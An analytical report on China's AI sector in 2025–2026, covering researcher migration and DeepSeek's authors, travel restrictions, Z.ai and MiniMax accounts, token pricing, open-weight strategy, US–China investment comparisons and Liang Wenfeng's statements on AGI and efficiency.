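These conference counts classify researchers by where they work, so a Tsinghua graduate at Google in California counts as American. The Economist instead classified researchers by where they studied first, which would make the same person Chinese. It used a random sample of 600 NeurIPS papers. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that half of the researchers had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% in 2019.

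### Why papers are a poor guide to frontier models

China is well ahead of the United States in AI publications but behind it in building the best models. The United States produced 50 notable models in 2025 and China 30, and every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American.

The main reason is that most papers and most notable models come from different kinds of organisation. Companies built 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, but in 2024 they produced only 11% of AI publications worldwide, while universities produced 68%. In China, companies produced 18% of publications and government institutions 25%. A country's publication share therefore mostly reflects its universities and public institutes, few of which have the compute to train a frontier model.

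Companies also keep much of their best work private, especially the leading American ones. The number of industry papers in the annual top 100 fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024, while industry's share of notable models kept growing. Since DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are more open, paper counts probably understate American companies' research more than Chinese companies'.

A paper count also gives every paper the same weight, so a modest improvement to a medical image classifier counts as much as the report on DeepSeek V3. DeepSeek's seven main papers on its models would be about one in 37,000 of the publications from 2024 alone. Most AI research is not about language models. About 34,000 of the publications from 2024 concerned generative AI, compared with 118,000 on computer vision, though a paper can belong to both groups.

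Citations correct for some of this, but researchers tend to cite work from their own country, which favours countries with many researchers. Stanford HAI warns of this home bias in patent citations, and it probably affects papers too. Recent papers have also had little time to collect citations, so the top 100 for 2024 could still change.

The count of notable models measures who leads more directly, but it is far from exact. Epoch AI picks the models by hand, for reasons such as a record result, historical importance or many citations. It counts a model toward a country if at least one author of the model's paper works at an institution there. The figures of 50 and 30 come from a snapshot of 12 February 2026. Stanford HAI's web page for the chapter gives 59 and 35, probably because Epoch keeps adding models. The ratio is about five to three in both cases.

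Frequent releases raise a company's count of notable models, whether or not each model is a large advance. OpenAI had 19 in 2025. Alibaba had 11, more than a third of the Chinese total. DeepSeek had only four, though its R1 affected the debate about Chinese AI more than any other release that year. The counts show that China has several capable developers, but they don't measure how close the best of them is to the frontier.

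Paper counts are more useful as a sign of how many people a country has trained. Someone who has published at NeurIPS has usually learned to design experiments and train models, and developers can hire them. According to The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent*, China has more active AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined.

### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers

DeepSeek lists its contributors by name, which makes it possible to trace their careers. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, did this for the 223 authors of its first five main papers. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published their update, which adds the papers on V3.2 and V4:

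| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Of these, entire career at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

Career histories are missing for 85 of the 356 authors. The share with wholly Chinese careers is therefore between 41%, if none of those 85 worked only in China, and 65%, if all of them did. Even at the lower figure, DeepSeek has recruited many researchers who never studied or worked at a foreign university or company.

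Foreign experience still matters at DeepSeek. Eighty authors, or 30% of those with known affiliations, have been affiliated with a US institution. They are the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most now work in China. The 31 people who appear on all seven papers also seem to have more international careers than the rest, since only ten are known to have worked solely in China.

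Zegart and Johnston's first study found that 24% of DeepSeek's contributors had American ties, so Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* goes too far when it describes the company's January 2025 model as the work of "a team entirely educated in China". Of the contributors with American ties, 63% had spent just one year in the United States. A year as a visiting student can teach someone a lot about research, but it would rarely give them access to the methods that American companies keep secret. These careers therefore give the follower explanation only modest support.

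The rise in citations is less impressive than it looks because everyone listed on a paper gets credit for all its citations. The success of DeepSeek's 2025 papers therefore raised the median by adding citations even for people who had published little else. In a policy brief, Stanford HAI compared DeepSeek's authors in 2025 with the 265 people behind the safety report on OpenAI's o1. The OpenAI group had a much higher average, 4,403 citations, but a median of only 338. A few famous scientists pull up the average, and an excellent engineer who has always worked in industry may have hardly any citations, so neither number is a good measure of how well a team trains models.

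DeepSeek is also only one company. It is known for its research papers, and its staff may differ from those of Alibaba or ByteDance, which can recruit from many more offices and departments.

### How many researchers return from America

The longest record of where AI researchers move is the Global AI Talent Tracker from MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's former think tank. It followed 675 researchers who wrote 175 randomly chosen papers from NeurIPS 2019. Of these researchers, 29% had earned their first degree in China, but only 11% worked at Chinese institutions, while 59% worked at American ones. Of those with Chinese first degrees, 56% were studying or working in the United States.

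When MacroPolo repeated the study for 2022, nearly half of the authors had been educated in China. The share working at Chinese institutions had risen to 28%, while the share at American institutions had fallen to 42%. Most of the increase in Chinese-educated authors that The Economist found between 2019 and 2025 had therefore happened by 2022. Even if everyone at a Chinese institution had been educated in China, roughly two in five of the Chinese-educated authors must still have worked abroad.

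The 2019 sample included 100 Chinese-educated researchers at American institutions. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, looked them up six years later. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. For a random sample of this size, the true share who stayed is probably between 79% and 92%. The 87% who stayed is close to the historical rate. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that through 2018 nine out of ten Chinese nationals with American AI doctorates stayed for at least five years.

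The Hoover update seems to show the opposite. Among DeepSeek's authors who had moved between countries, 70% ended up in China, and even those who had spent five or more years in the United States mostly returned. The Hoover Institution concludes that American institutions train researchers who then leave. But data on DeepSeek's authors can't show how common it is to return, because people who stay in America rarely appear on a Chinese company's papers. If 1,000 Chinese researchers went to America and 130 came back, a study of Chinese companies would find many of the 130 and almost none of the other 870.

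Sheehan and Zhuang's sample is better for estimating how many people leave, but it includes only researchers who were already in America in 2019, so it can't show how many students have since decided not to go. Sheehan and Zhuang suspect that more students are staying in China, partly because they can now do frontier research there. If so, the United States could keep almost all the Chinese researchers it has and still gradually lose its advantage because fewer new ones arrive.

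Even if only a small share of researchers return to China, the effect can be large when they are the right people. Of the ten who moved to China, two founded companies, two became leaders at large technology groups and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI.

Yang earned his first degree at Tsinghua in 2015 and a doctorate in 2019 at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he was the lead author of widely cited papers. He founded Moonshot in 2023. When Kimi K3 came out, his former adviser, Russ Salakhutdinov, who once directed AI research at Apple, called it "a huge win for the open-source community". O'Brien (2026) also reports in *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own* that the American company behind the coding tool Cursor based one of its top products on Moonshot's K2.5.

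His career is a reason to be careful with national labels. He was partly trained at Carnegie Mellon but left four years before he started Moonshot. K3's attention design and optimiser are recent work by a team in Beijing. His American education may have made Moonshot possible without explaining any particular advance in its models.

### Recruitment, visas and travel limits

Chinese companies compete hard for the available researchers. In July 2026, large Chinese technology groups were courting recruits in Seoul at ICML, another leading AI conference. According to Leiphone's *ICML 2026现场直击*, the recruiting moved from the exhibition stands to restaurants, cafés and a cruise boat. Companies also hire each other's staff. For example, about 30 members of ByteDance's AI team went to Tencent.

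Researchers have many employers to choose from, since dozens of Chinese companies develop their own models. This gives them bargaining power and helps methods spread, but it may also divide the best people among too many companies. If ten companies each employ five specialists in large training runs, all ten can build a good model, but none has the fifty specialists who might build the best one.

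The government also competes for researchers abroad. RIETI's *China in Transition* describes a national recruitment drive that began with the Thousand Talents Plan in 2008, followed by rival programmes in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Business Report's *Is America losing its edge in the global talent race?* summarises a 2026 New York Times article reporting that China offers competitive salaries, research funding and relocation packages. These offers go to scientists in many fields, so they are only indirect evidence of what AI developers pay.

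American policy has probably helped China keep its graduates. Since 2018 Chinese students and researchers have faced visa restrictions and long delays, and some could not be sure of finishing their degrees in the United States. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of Chinese university researchers said they felt racially profiled by the US government. Funding cuts and stricter immigration policies have also made the United States less attractive, according to the Business Report summary.

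Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, including 80% in the last year. The company that supplied the data identifies only talent outside China, so the figure may have little bearing on Chinese researchers. This gap in the data also explains why the AI Index can rank the United States first for AI talent while The Economist puts China far ahead.

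Chinese authors submitted the most papers to IJCAI 2026, a long-established AI conference, but visa problems stopped many of them from attending, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*.

Beijing has made it harder for top AI staff to leave. The controls began at DeepSeek, and The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that companies have asked senior researchers to hand in their passports. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that important AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba, needed official approval before travelling abroad. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that by September the requirement also covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives. These reports rely on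 anonymous sources, but they agree with one another and describe a steady expansion.

Part of the policy is public. On 15 September 2026, new State Council rules took effect that let China stop citizens from leaving if they break its regulations on technology imports and exports. People who engage in illegal activities abroad can lose the right to leave for six months to three years after they return. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) quotes the political scientist Chong Ja Ian, who expects the vague wording to give officials wide discretion.

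Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company, was one of the events that alarmed officials, and Beijing eventually forced Meta to undo the deal. The travel limits support only part of the state-direction explanation. They show that the government considers a small number of people important enough to restrict their movements, but not that it tells them what to work on.

The limits could also backfire if the government keeps its current experts but loses future ones. A student who hopes for an international career now has a reason to leave China before becoming important enough to need permission. Someone like Yang, with a good position in America, might hesitate to return if it could mean giving up a passport.

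### Many researchers, few chips

A shortage of capable researchers does not seem to be the main constraint on Chinese developers. DeepSeek's pool of authors grew from 223 to 356 in about a year, even though the second study used a stricter rule for whom to include. New entrants have also assembled teams quickly. Gul points out that the phone maker Xiaomi released its first MiMo models only in 2025, and that within 12 months they accounted for nearly a fifth of all tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Xiaomi may have had help from Claude's outputs, if Anthropic's accusation is right, but it still needed people who could train and run a model.

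The shortage of chips is much clearer. Pilz and Khan projected that DeepSeek would have about 35,000 B300 equivalents at the end of 2026, or roughly 100 for each of the 356 authors. A typical leading American developer, with 1.37 million, would need almost 14,000 researchers to have as few chips per person. The comparison is crude, because many of the chips run models for customers and some of the authors may have left DeepSeek, but American developers would still need implausibly large research teams to erase the difference.

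With so few chips per person, hiring more researchers brings diminishing returns. Suppose a company can run 20 medium-sized experiments a month and its researchers propose 40. Doubling the staff might produce 80 proposals. The best 20 would be somewhat better than before, but the company still could not test the other 60. It would gain more from doubling the number of experiments it can run.

It makes sense for a company with scarce compute to put many of its researchers to work on saving it. However, a typical American developer would gain far more compute from the same work, since a 10% saving would free 137,000 B300 equivalents there and 3,500 at DeepSeek. The difference is that the American developer can also order more chips.

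Scarce compute also affects which ideas researchers can test. They can try a new optimiser or a way to compress the key-value cache on a small model, and such improvements feature prominently in DeepSeek's and Moonshot's reports. Other questions, such as whether a method stays stable on 100,000 chips, are hard to answer without a very large run. Researchers learn to manage such runs mainly by doing them, so China could have plenty of good researchers but too few with experience at the largest scale. The career studies can't show whether this is so, because they record where people worked but not what they worked on.

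ByteDance's Seed team reportedly lost more than 70 people in about a year, even though it has about ten times as much compute as DeepSeek. This suggests that compute may not be the main thing that keeps researchers in a job, but without Seed's total staff numbers, it is unclear whether that is a high rate of departures. DeepSeek's core group appears to have been more stable. The 2025 study identified a key team of 31, and 31 people appear on all seven papers up to V4. They may have stayed for the research, the pay or the company's culture, but some may no longer have been there, since developers sometimes credit people who have already left.

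The comparison gives little support to the idea that a lack of chips drives researchers away, but doesn't rule it out. DeepSeek was also the first company to face the travel limits, so some of its staff may have had fewer chances to leave. As the limits spread, low turnover will become weaker evidence that researchers are content.

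## Company accounts, prices and investment

Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* calls them the first two companies in the world to go public with AI models as their whole business. They have to publish what they earn and spend, so their accounts are the best evidence on the economics of a Chinese frontier developer. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek are still private, and the large technology groups combine their AI teams' results with those of other businesses.

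### What Z.ai and MiniMax earn and spend

The table gives results for the first halves of 2025 and 2026 in millions of dollars, with Z.ai's yuan figures converted at 6.9 yuan to the dollar. Cost of sales is what a company pays to deliver its service, which for these two companies includes the computing used to process customers' requests. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after that cost.

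| | Z.ai, 2025 | Z.ai, 2026 | MiniMax, 2025 | MiniMax, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 28 | 138 | 30 | 117 |
| Cost of sales | 14 | 102 | 27 | 96 |
| Gross margin | 50% | 26% | 12% | 18% |
| Research and development | 231 | 309 | 124 | 297 |
| Of which computing | 166 | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Reported loss | 342 | 300 | 402 | 358 |
| Adjusted loss | 254 | 284 | 139 | 293 |

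Z.ai's 2026 figures come from Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) and iFeng's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元，同比增长399.7%* (2026), and its research computing bill comes from China Innovation Watch. MiniMax's 2026 figures come from its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) and 卜's *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%*.

The adjusted loss is a better guide to how the business is doing than the loss before tax, because it leaves out share-based pay and changes in the book value of financial instruments. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows a loss before tax of $1.87 billion on revenue of $79 million, but an adjusted loss of about $250 million. Much of the difference came from a rise in the value of investors' shares, which accounting rules can treat as a loss to the company.

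Z.ai and MiniMax both spend more than twice their revenue on research. Z.ai's gross profit grew by about 160 million yuan between the two periods, while its research spending grew by about 540 million. Computing took up roughly 70% of Z.ai's research budget in the first half of 2025. ChinaTalk found in the prospectuses that MiniMax owns no training clusters and that Z.ai's five largest suppliers in 2025 were all cloud companies, so both rent most of their compute.

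Both companies' margins fell between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, even though they were selling far more. MiniMax's margin was 18% in the first half of 2026, up from 12% a year earlier, which the company credits to more efficient infrastructure. But it was down from 34% in the second half of 2025, calculated by subtracting the first half's results from the full year's. By the same calculation, Z.ai's margin fell from 38% to 26%.

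At Z.ai the main reason is a change in what it sells. In the first half of 2026, 86.5% of its revenue came from its cloud platform, mostly through an API, which lets customers' software use the model over the internet and is billed by the token. A year earlier, 85% of its revenue had come from installing models on customers' own servers. The cloud business has a lower margin but grew 27-fold, mainly because programmers' agents use so many tokens. The change also made the state less important as a customer. Telecoms companies and other public-sector clients accounted for 43% of Z.ai's installation revenue in the first nine months of 2025, but installations have since shrunk to 13.5% of its total revenue.

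Revenue has grown so fast that the half-year accounts were out of date when they appeared. Z.ai told investors that its annualised revenue, calculated as August's revenue multiplied by 12, had reached $1.6 billion by the end of August. That means it brought in about $130 million in August, almost as much as in the previous six months. At the API's margin of 24.6%, this would produce about $33 million of gross profit a month, compared with the $51 million a month Z.ai had been spending on research. If sales hold up, gross profit could cover nearly two-thirds of Z.ai's earlier research budget. MiniMax, which has annualised revenue of more than $800 million and a lower margin, could cover about a quarter of its own.

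### Prices from 2024 to 2026

The low prices of Chinese models date from a price war in May 2024. DeepSeek launched V2 at 1 yuan (about 14 cents) per million input tokens, and within weeks ByteDance and Alibaba had also cut their prices deeply. Baidu made two smaller models free. Such prices left Z.ai, a developer without another business to support it, selling tokens through its API for slightly less than they cost to produce. According to its accounts, the API had a gross margin of −0.4% in the first half of 2025.

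Prices for Chinese models are no longer only falling. According to a Bank of America calculation reported by O'Brien, Kimi K3 was the most expensive Chinese model yet when it launched in July 2026, though it was half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The discount was much smaller in use, with K3 only about 10% cheaper per task on the Artificial Analysis index. Moonshot was evidently confident that customers would pay for quality. Even so, *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) found in June that Chinese companies were still competing aggressively on price as their models grew.

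Z.ai's results suggest that customers have received much of the benefit of cheaper computing. The company says its inference cost per token fell by 80% in the first half of 2026. If revenue per token had stayed the same, a business that had been breaking even would now have a margin of 80%. Z.ai's API margin was 24.6%, so its average revenue per token probably fell a lot too. That could have happened without cuts to list prices, because coding agents use a lot of cheap cached input.

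As a simplified example of how a chip shortage affects the margin, suppose a developer rents a server for $24 an hour and uses it to sell 12 million tokens an hour.

cost per million tokens = hourly rent / millions of tokens sold per hour = $24 / 12 = $2

gross margin = 1 − cost / price

At a price of $2.50 per million tokens, the margin is 20%, close to MiniMax's. If a shortage pushes the rent up to $36, the cost rises to $3 and the developer loses 50 cents on every million tokens. It can restore the 20% margin by charging $3.75. Some customers will leave, but in a shortage demand may already have exceeded what the server could handle. If customers wanted 18 million tokens an hour at the old price and 12 million at the new one, the developer still sells everything it can produce.

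Shortages hurt developers that need more chips but help those that already have them. For example, a competitor with a long contract at the old rent still has a cost of $2, so at the higher market price of $3.75 its margin is 47%.

Engineers can also change the result by getting more tokens from each server. If they triple its output to 36 million tokens an hour, the cost at the higher rent falls to $1. The developer can then halve its price to about $1.88 and still have a margin of 47%, and its revenue from each server rises by half if customers buy all the tokens. Without the extra output, a price cut would only make more customers queue for the same chips. MiniMax has announced a similar plan. In 刘 (2026), *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策*, its founder, Yan Junjie, says that M3.1 should cost a third as much to run as M3 did at launch. He says MiniMax will then cut prices to attract more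 users, and margins should keep improving.

### The commercial case for open weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up income but reaches customers it could not have found or served itself. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission counted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The people who made them have learned to use Qwen and may later pay for a larger version.

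Open weights also help with trust. A foreign bank may not want to send its data to a company in Beijing, but it can run a downloaded model on its own servers. Startups can build products on such a model without fearing that the supplier will cut them off. Cursor did not at first disclose that it had built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and its co-founder later called the omission "a miss", according to Fortune (2026). Moonshot gained publicity that a small company would struggle to buy.

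Alibaba gets a further benefit because it sells cloud computing. A customer who downloads Qwen for free still has to run it somewhere, and Alibaba can rent out the servers. Giving software away also costs less in China than in America. Goldman Sachs observes that Chinese companies and consumers rarely pay for software and that all the leading chatbots are free.

The lost revenue is hard to measure. When an American cloud company serves an open Chinese model, the developer may get nothing, but some of those customers would never have bought from it directly. A model's size also protects the developer's sales. Most K3 users have to pay someone to run it because it is far too large for an ordinary company's hardware. Z.ai's API revenue grew 27-fold while the company was publishing the weights of its main models. A developer short of chips loses even less, because it would have had to turn some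 of those customers away. DeepSeek was short of chips when it launched V4-Pro.

These conditions don't hold for every company. Alibaba, which has its own cloud and chips, kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private, and ByteDance has generally kept its main Doubao models closed. Z.ai predicts in its prospectus that open models will drive technical innovation while closed ones "take the lead in commercial applications and enterprise services". If that is right, developers have more reason to close their best models as their revenue and chip supply grow. Openness makes the most sense for a developer that needs attention and has little computing capacity to sell.

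### Moonshot, DeepSeek and their investors

Revenue figures for the private companies are estimates or statements to investors. *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (China Money Network, September 2026) gives annualised figures compiled by the research firm Rhodium Group. ByteDance led with about $4 billion, followed by Alibaba with $2.4 billion, Z.ai with $1.8 billion, Moonshot with $1 billion, MiniMax with $800 million and DeepSeek with $500 million. OpenAI had $40 billion and Anthropic $65 billion. Annualised figures project a recent month's revenue over a full year, so they can overstate the revenue of companies that are growing irregularly.

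DeepSeek is the best known abroad of the Chinese companies on this list, but it earns the least. Its income mattered little while Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund paid for the research, but that changed in June 2026, when DeepSeek raised a record $7.4 billion (Dina, 2026, *China’s AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days*). It has since hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, an exchange for technology companies, and was about to appoint its first chief financial officer. Investors reportedly value it at $74 billion, about 150 times its annualised revenue, compared with a multiple of 21 for Anthropic.

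Moonshot's value has risen even faster. Caixin (2026) reported in May that Moonshot had completed a funding round at a valuation of $8 billion and immediately opened another at $17 billion, later raised to $18 billion. By July it was worth $35 billion. It has not published a prospectus for its planned Hong Kong listing, so its research budget and losses are unknown.

Such valuations are unstable. CAISI puts Z.ai's market value at $7 billion when it listed. It passed 1 trillion Hong Kong dollars (about $128 billion) on 22 June, but CAISI puts it at $65 billion in mid-July. At the end of August it was about $71 billion, still ten times the value at listing. A developer that plans to pay for its next model by selling shares could raise twice as much in one month as in another.

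### Comparing Chinese and American investment

The large technology groups spend far more than the start-ups, mainly on data centres and the chips inside them. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* forecasts that Chinese capital spending on AI infrastructure will double in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), with ByteDance contributing most to the increase. Capital investment of all kinds by Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu totalled 208 billion yuan in the first half. Alibaba alone invested 126 billion yuan in the year to March, up from 86 billion, according to *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026) from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies.

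The American lead depends heavily on which kind of money an analyst counts:

| Measure | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $12.4 billion | $285.9 billion | 23 to 1 |
| Start-up funding, first quarter of 2026 | $16.2 billion | $172 billion (three companies) | 11 to 1 |
| Annualised revenue from AI models, September 2026 | $10.7 billion | $105 billion (two companies) | 10 to 1 |
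| AI infrastructure spending, 2026 (projection) | $139 billion | about $800 billion | 6 to 1 |

The first row, from Stanford's AI Index, is the most widely quoted and the most misleading. It counts money that investors put into private companies but leaves out what established companies invest in their own businesses. Alibaba's investments in the year to March came to about $18 billion, more than the Chinese total in that row. American companies also invest heavily in themselves, so including this spending narrows the gap from 23 to 1 to about 6 to 1 but doesn't close it.

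Figures for private investment also leave out much of the state's funding. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* lists government budgets, state-dominated banks and state-backed venture funds among the main sources of finance for AI and related technology. But little of this money may reach the developers of frontier models. Rhodium Group expects state-led investment to remain focused on chips. Z.ai has received substantial government grants, while MiniMax has sought much less public money.

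A comparison based on 2025 figures also understates what the leading Chinese start-ups can now spend. The Bamboo Works reports in *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* that Chinese AI start-ups raised more in the first three months of 2026 than the AI Index recorded for all of 2025. The two sources use different methods, but DeepSeek's June funding round alone was worth 60% of the 2025 total.

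Even infrastructure spending is an imperfect guide to compute, because in China data centres cost less to build than elsewhere and restricted chips cost far more. The leading American developers have about ten times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, a larger gap than the 6 to 1 ratio in infrastructure spending. Expensive or less efficient chips could explain part of the difference. So could the inclusion in the spending figures of telecoms companies, whose data centres contribute little to frontier models.

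### The funding strain reported in November 2026

On 20 November 2026 the New York Times reported that Chinese technology companies were struggling to find the money to keep up with American ones. The article, as quoted in Political Wire's *China’s AI Ambitions Are Running Into a Money Problem* (2026), contrasted Anthropic, which had just raised more than $80 billion by going public, with Chinese competitors in "a far more unforgiving financial landscape". Stan (2026), in *China’s AI financing gap*, traces the article's spending figures to Rhodium Group's September report. Because the article drew on that report, adding interviews and market news, the two do not independently confirm each other.

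Revenue from AI models covers less than 8% of this year's infrastructure spending, a figure that appears to compare $10.7 billion of annualised revenue with $139 billion of investment. But data centres last for years, and they also support advertising, shopping and ordinary cloud services. The same calculation for the United States, counting only OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, gives 13%. American companies are doing better on this measure, but the difference is too small to explain why the American boom would be affordable and the Chinese one would not.

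The change in cash flow is more worrying. Free cash flow is the money a company has left after its running costs and investments. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. That of five large American groups fell from $191 billion to $14 billion over the same periods. The American groups made up for this by borrowing a net $163 billion in six months, mostly through long-term bonds. Chinese companies rely more on bank loans and selling shares, which makes them vulnerable when share prices fall. By November the STAR 50, an index of companies on Shanghai's STAR Market, had lost 43% since late July.

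Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium study, told the New York Times that in the long run financing would probably be "more decisive" than chip controls. DeepSeek's founder has said, "We simply can’t afford to train the largest models." A rough calculation supports this for the start-ups. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek once assumed for an H800, renting the equivalent of a typical leading American developer's chips would cost about $60 billion a year, eight times what DeepSeek raised in June. Z.ai's research budget for the first half of 2026 would have covered the rent on only about 14,000 B300 equivalents over that period, 1% of the American figure. At its present size, Z.ai could not close that gap however far export controls were relaxed.

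Money explains less about DeepSeek's present position, because since June the company has probably been able to afford more chips than it can get. At the same price, renting the 35,000 B300 equivalents that Pilz and Khan attribute to it would cost about $1.5 billion a year, and $7.4 billion would pay for several times as much, although DeepSeek has to make the money last and can't be sure of the price.

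A shortage of chips also limited the large groups' spending at first. Rhodium Group attributes a decline in Tencent's capital spending in 2025 to the difficulty of obtaining them. In 2026 supplies improved, spending doubled and the groups' free cash flow disappeared. A chip shortage can hide a lack of money, because companies keep the cash they would otherwise have spent on chips. The November rule on renting chips abroad could restrict supplies again, and Tencent and Alibaba warned that it would slow their growth in AI.

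### Profit, market share or progress

Neither listed company is trying to make a profit now. In the first half of 2026, each spent about three times as much on research and development as on delivering its service. Research spending includes salaries, but if computing still made up 70% of Z.ai's research spending, the company spent roughly twice as much on research computing as on its total cost of serving customers, and most of its compute budget went to developing better models.

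The falling margins and MiniMax's promise to turn savings into lower prices suggest that companies are seeking market share. But MiniMax also cut its marketing budget by 90% in the first nine months of 2025, when its largest source of revenue was Talkie, a consumer app for chatting with AI companions. A company that wanted users above all would have kept advertising. Investors have also made the two aims hard to separate. Caixin reports that they now value model companies mainly by coding ability and revenue, so a developer that wants money for its next model has to show growing sales, even at a thin margin.

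If Z.ai's August revenue had the same margin as its API did in the first half, serving customers cost about $100 million that month, twice its earlier monthly research budget. In that case, either Z.ai has raised its research spending steeply since June or it now uses more of its compute for customers than for new models. Its next full-year results should show which, probably in spring 2027, since it published the last set at the end of March.

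## What companies and the government say they want

Company accounts show how a developer spends its money, but not what its managers want to achieve. Founders and officials state their aims directly, but always with an audience in mind. Founders talk to researchers they hope to hire and investors whose money they need, and a grand aim appeals to both. Officials write plans for ministries and provinces, and give speeches that foreign governments will hear.

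### Liang Wenfeng from 2023 to 2026

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has the longest record of statements about artificial general intelligence (AGI). "We're going to do AGI," he said in a May 2023 interview, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023). He said there was probably no commercial reason to do it, because basic research earns a low return, and that the motive was curiosity. Venture capitalists had been wary because they wanted products and a quick exit.

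In July 2024 he told the same interviewer that DeepSeek would not switch to closed models and had no short-term plans to raise money. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, adding that the problem was the American ban on advanced chips.

By May 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was asking investors for 50 billion yuan. A transcript of his meeting with them spread online in July and is probably genuine. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) reports that DeepSeek had not confirmed it, but *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that an institution that invested in the company did. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) had also reported the main message two months before the leak.

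Liang told the investors that AGI was still the goal, that products for consumers and businesses were by-products, and that a full turn to commercial work was very distant. Founders who need money don't usually say this, which makes it more credible, but Liang was in an unusually strong position. *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (The Low Down, 2026) reports that he contributed 40% of the round, and *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) describes how leading it let him keep control. He could be blunt, and he was also risking about 20 billion yuan of his own money on the plan.

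He did not dismiss profit altogether, saying "In the end we have to survive." He expected a few hundred million dollars of business revenue in 2026, in line with Rhodium Group's later estimate, and thought DeepSeek might make a net profit in 2027. If technical progress stopped, he thought the company could live on selling access to its models.

His account of DeepSeek's prices is the most specific part of the transcript. The company sets them so that revenue pays for the hardware in ten months, which Liang equated with a sixfold return. The two figures match if the hardware lasts five years:

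60 months of use / 10 months to recover the cost = 6

If the chips stay busy, hardware takes up only a sixth of revenue, leaving the rest for electricity, staff, research and profit. In 2024 Liang said his margin over costs was small. Either costs have fallen much faster than prices since then, or he now considers a larger profit reasonable.

Liang still calls this restraint, because he believes customers would use almost as many tokens at twice the price. If so, DeepSeek is giving up nearly half the revenue it could earn. That estimate is probably too high, since customers could switch to Kimi or GLM if DeepSeek alone raised its prices.

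He also argued that open weights cost DeepSeek nothing at these prices, because no other company can run its models cheaply enough to make money. This may be true in China, but is less certain for American cloud companies with better chips. DeepSeek has kept its promise of openness so far, though it now sets safety conditions for releasing its strongest models. Liang told the investors that those models would probably stay open, according to The Express Tribune's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026).

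### Liang's reasons for efficiency

Press summaries of the meeting simplified what Liang said about efficiency. According to 蕃新聞's *DeepSeek押注AGI路線 創辦人梁文峰：克制本身就是戰略* (2026), he said it came from constraint, not philosophical choice. The longer record by 李 and 温 includes that reason and two others. Liang said that larger models work better and that only a lack of compute stopped DeepSeek from building them. He also called low cost part of the company's vision, because ordinary people have to pay for AI. The third reason is that cheaper computation lets DeepSeek train a larger model on the same chips.

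The first and third reasons support the scarcity explanation, and they make efficiency a means to progress. The second is harder to check, but DeepSeek's low prices since 2024 are consistent with it.

Liang rejected the market explanation. He said commercial companies have little reason to pursue efficiency because a company with low costs can't charge much, and that this is why other start-ups don't talk about it. But MiniMax and Z.ai both publicise their efforts to cut costs, and MiniMax expects lower prices to win it users. Liang was also speaking to people who could have invested in his rivals instead.

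Liang estimated that the largest American models used about 800 billion parameters per token, while Chinese ones used tens of billions. Training a model of the American size would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, more than Pilz and Khan's estimate of all DeepSeek's compute. He said the entire 50 billion yuan would not be enough. That is plausible at the price AsiaOne gave for the end of October, over 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server. If each server holds eight chips, 50,000 chips would cost over 125 billion yuan. American companies pay far less for the same hardware, so Liang's 2026 complaint about money is partly a repeat of his 2024 complaint about export controls.

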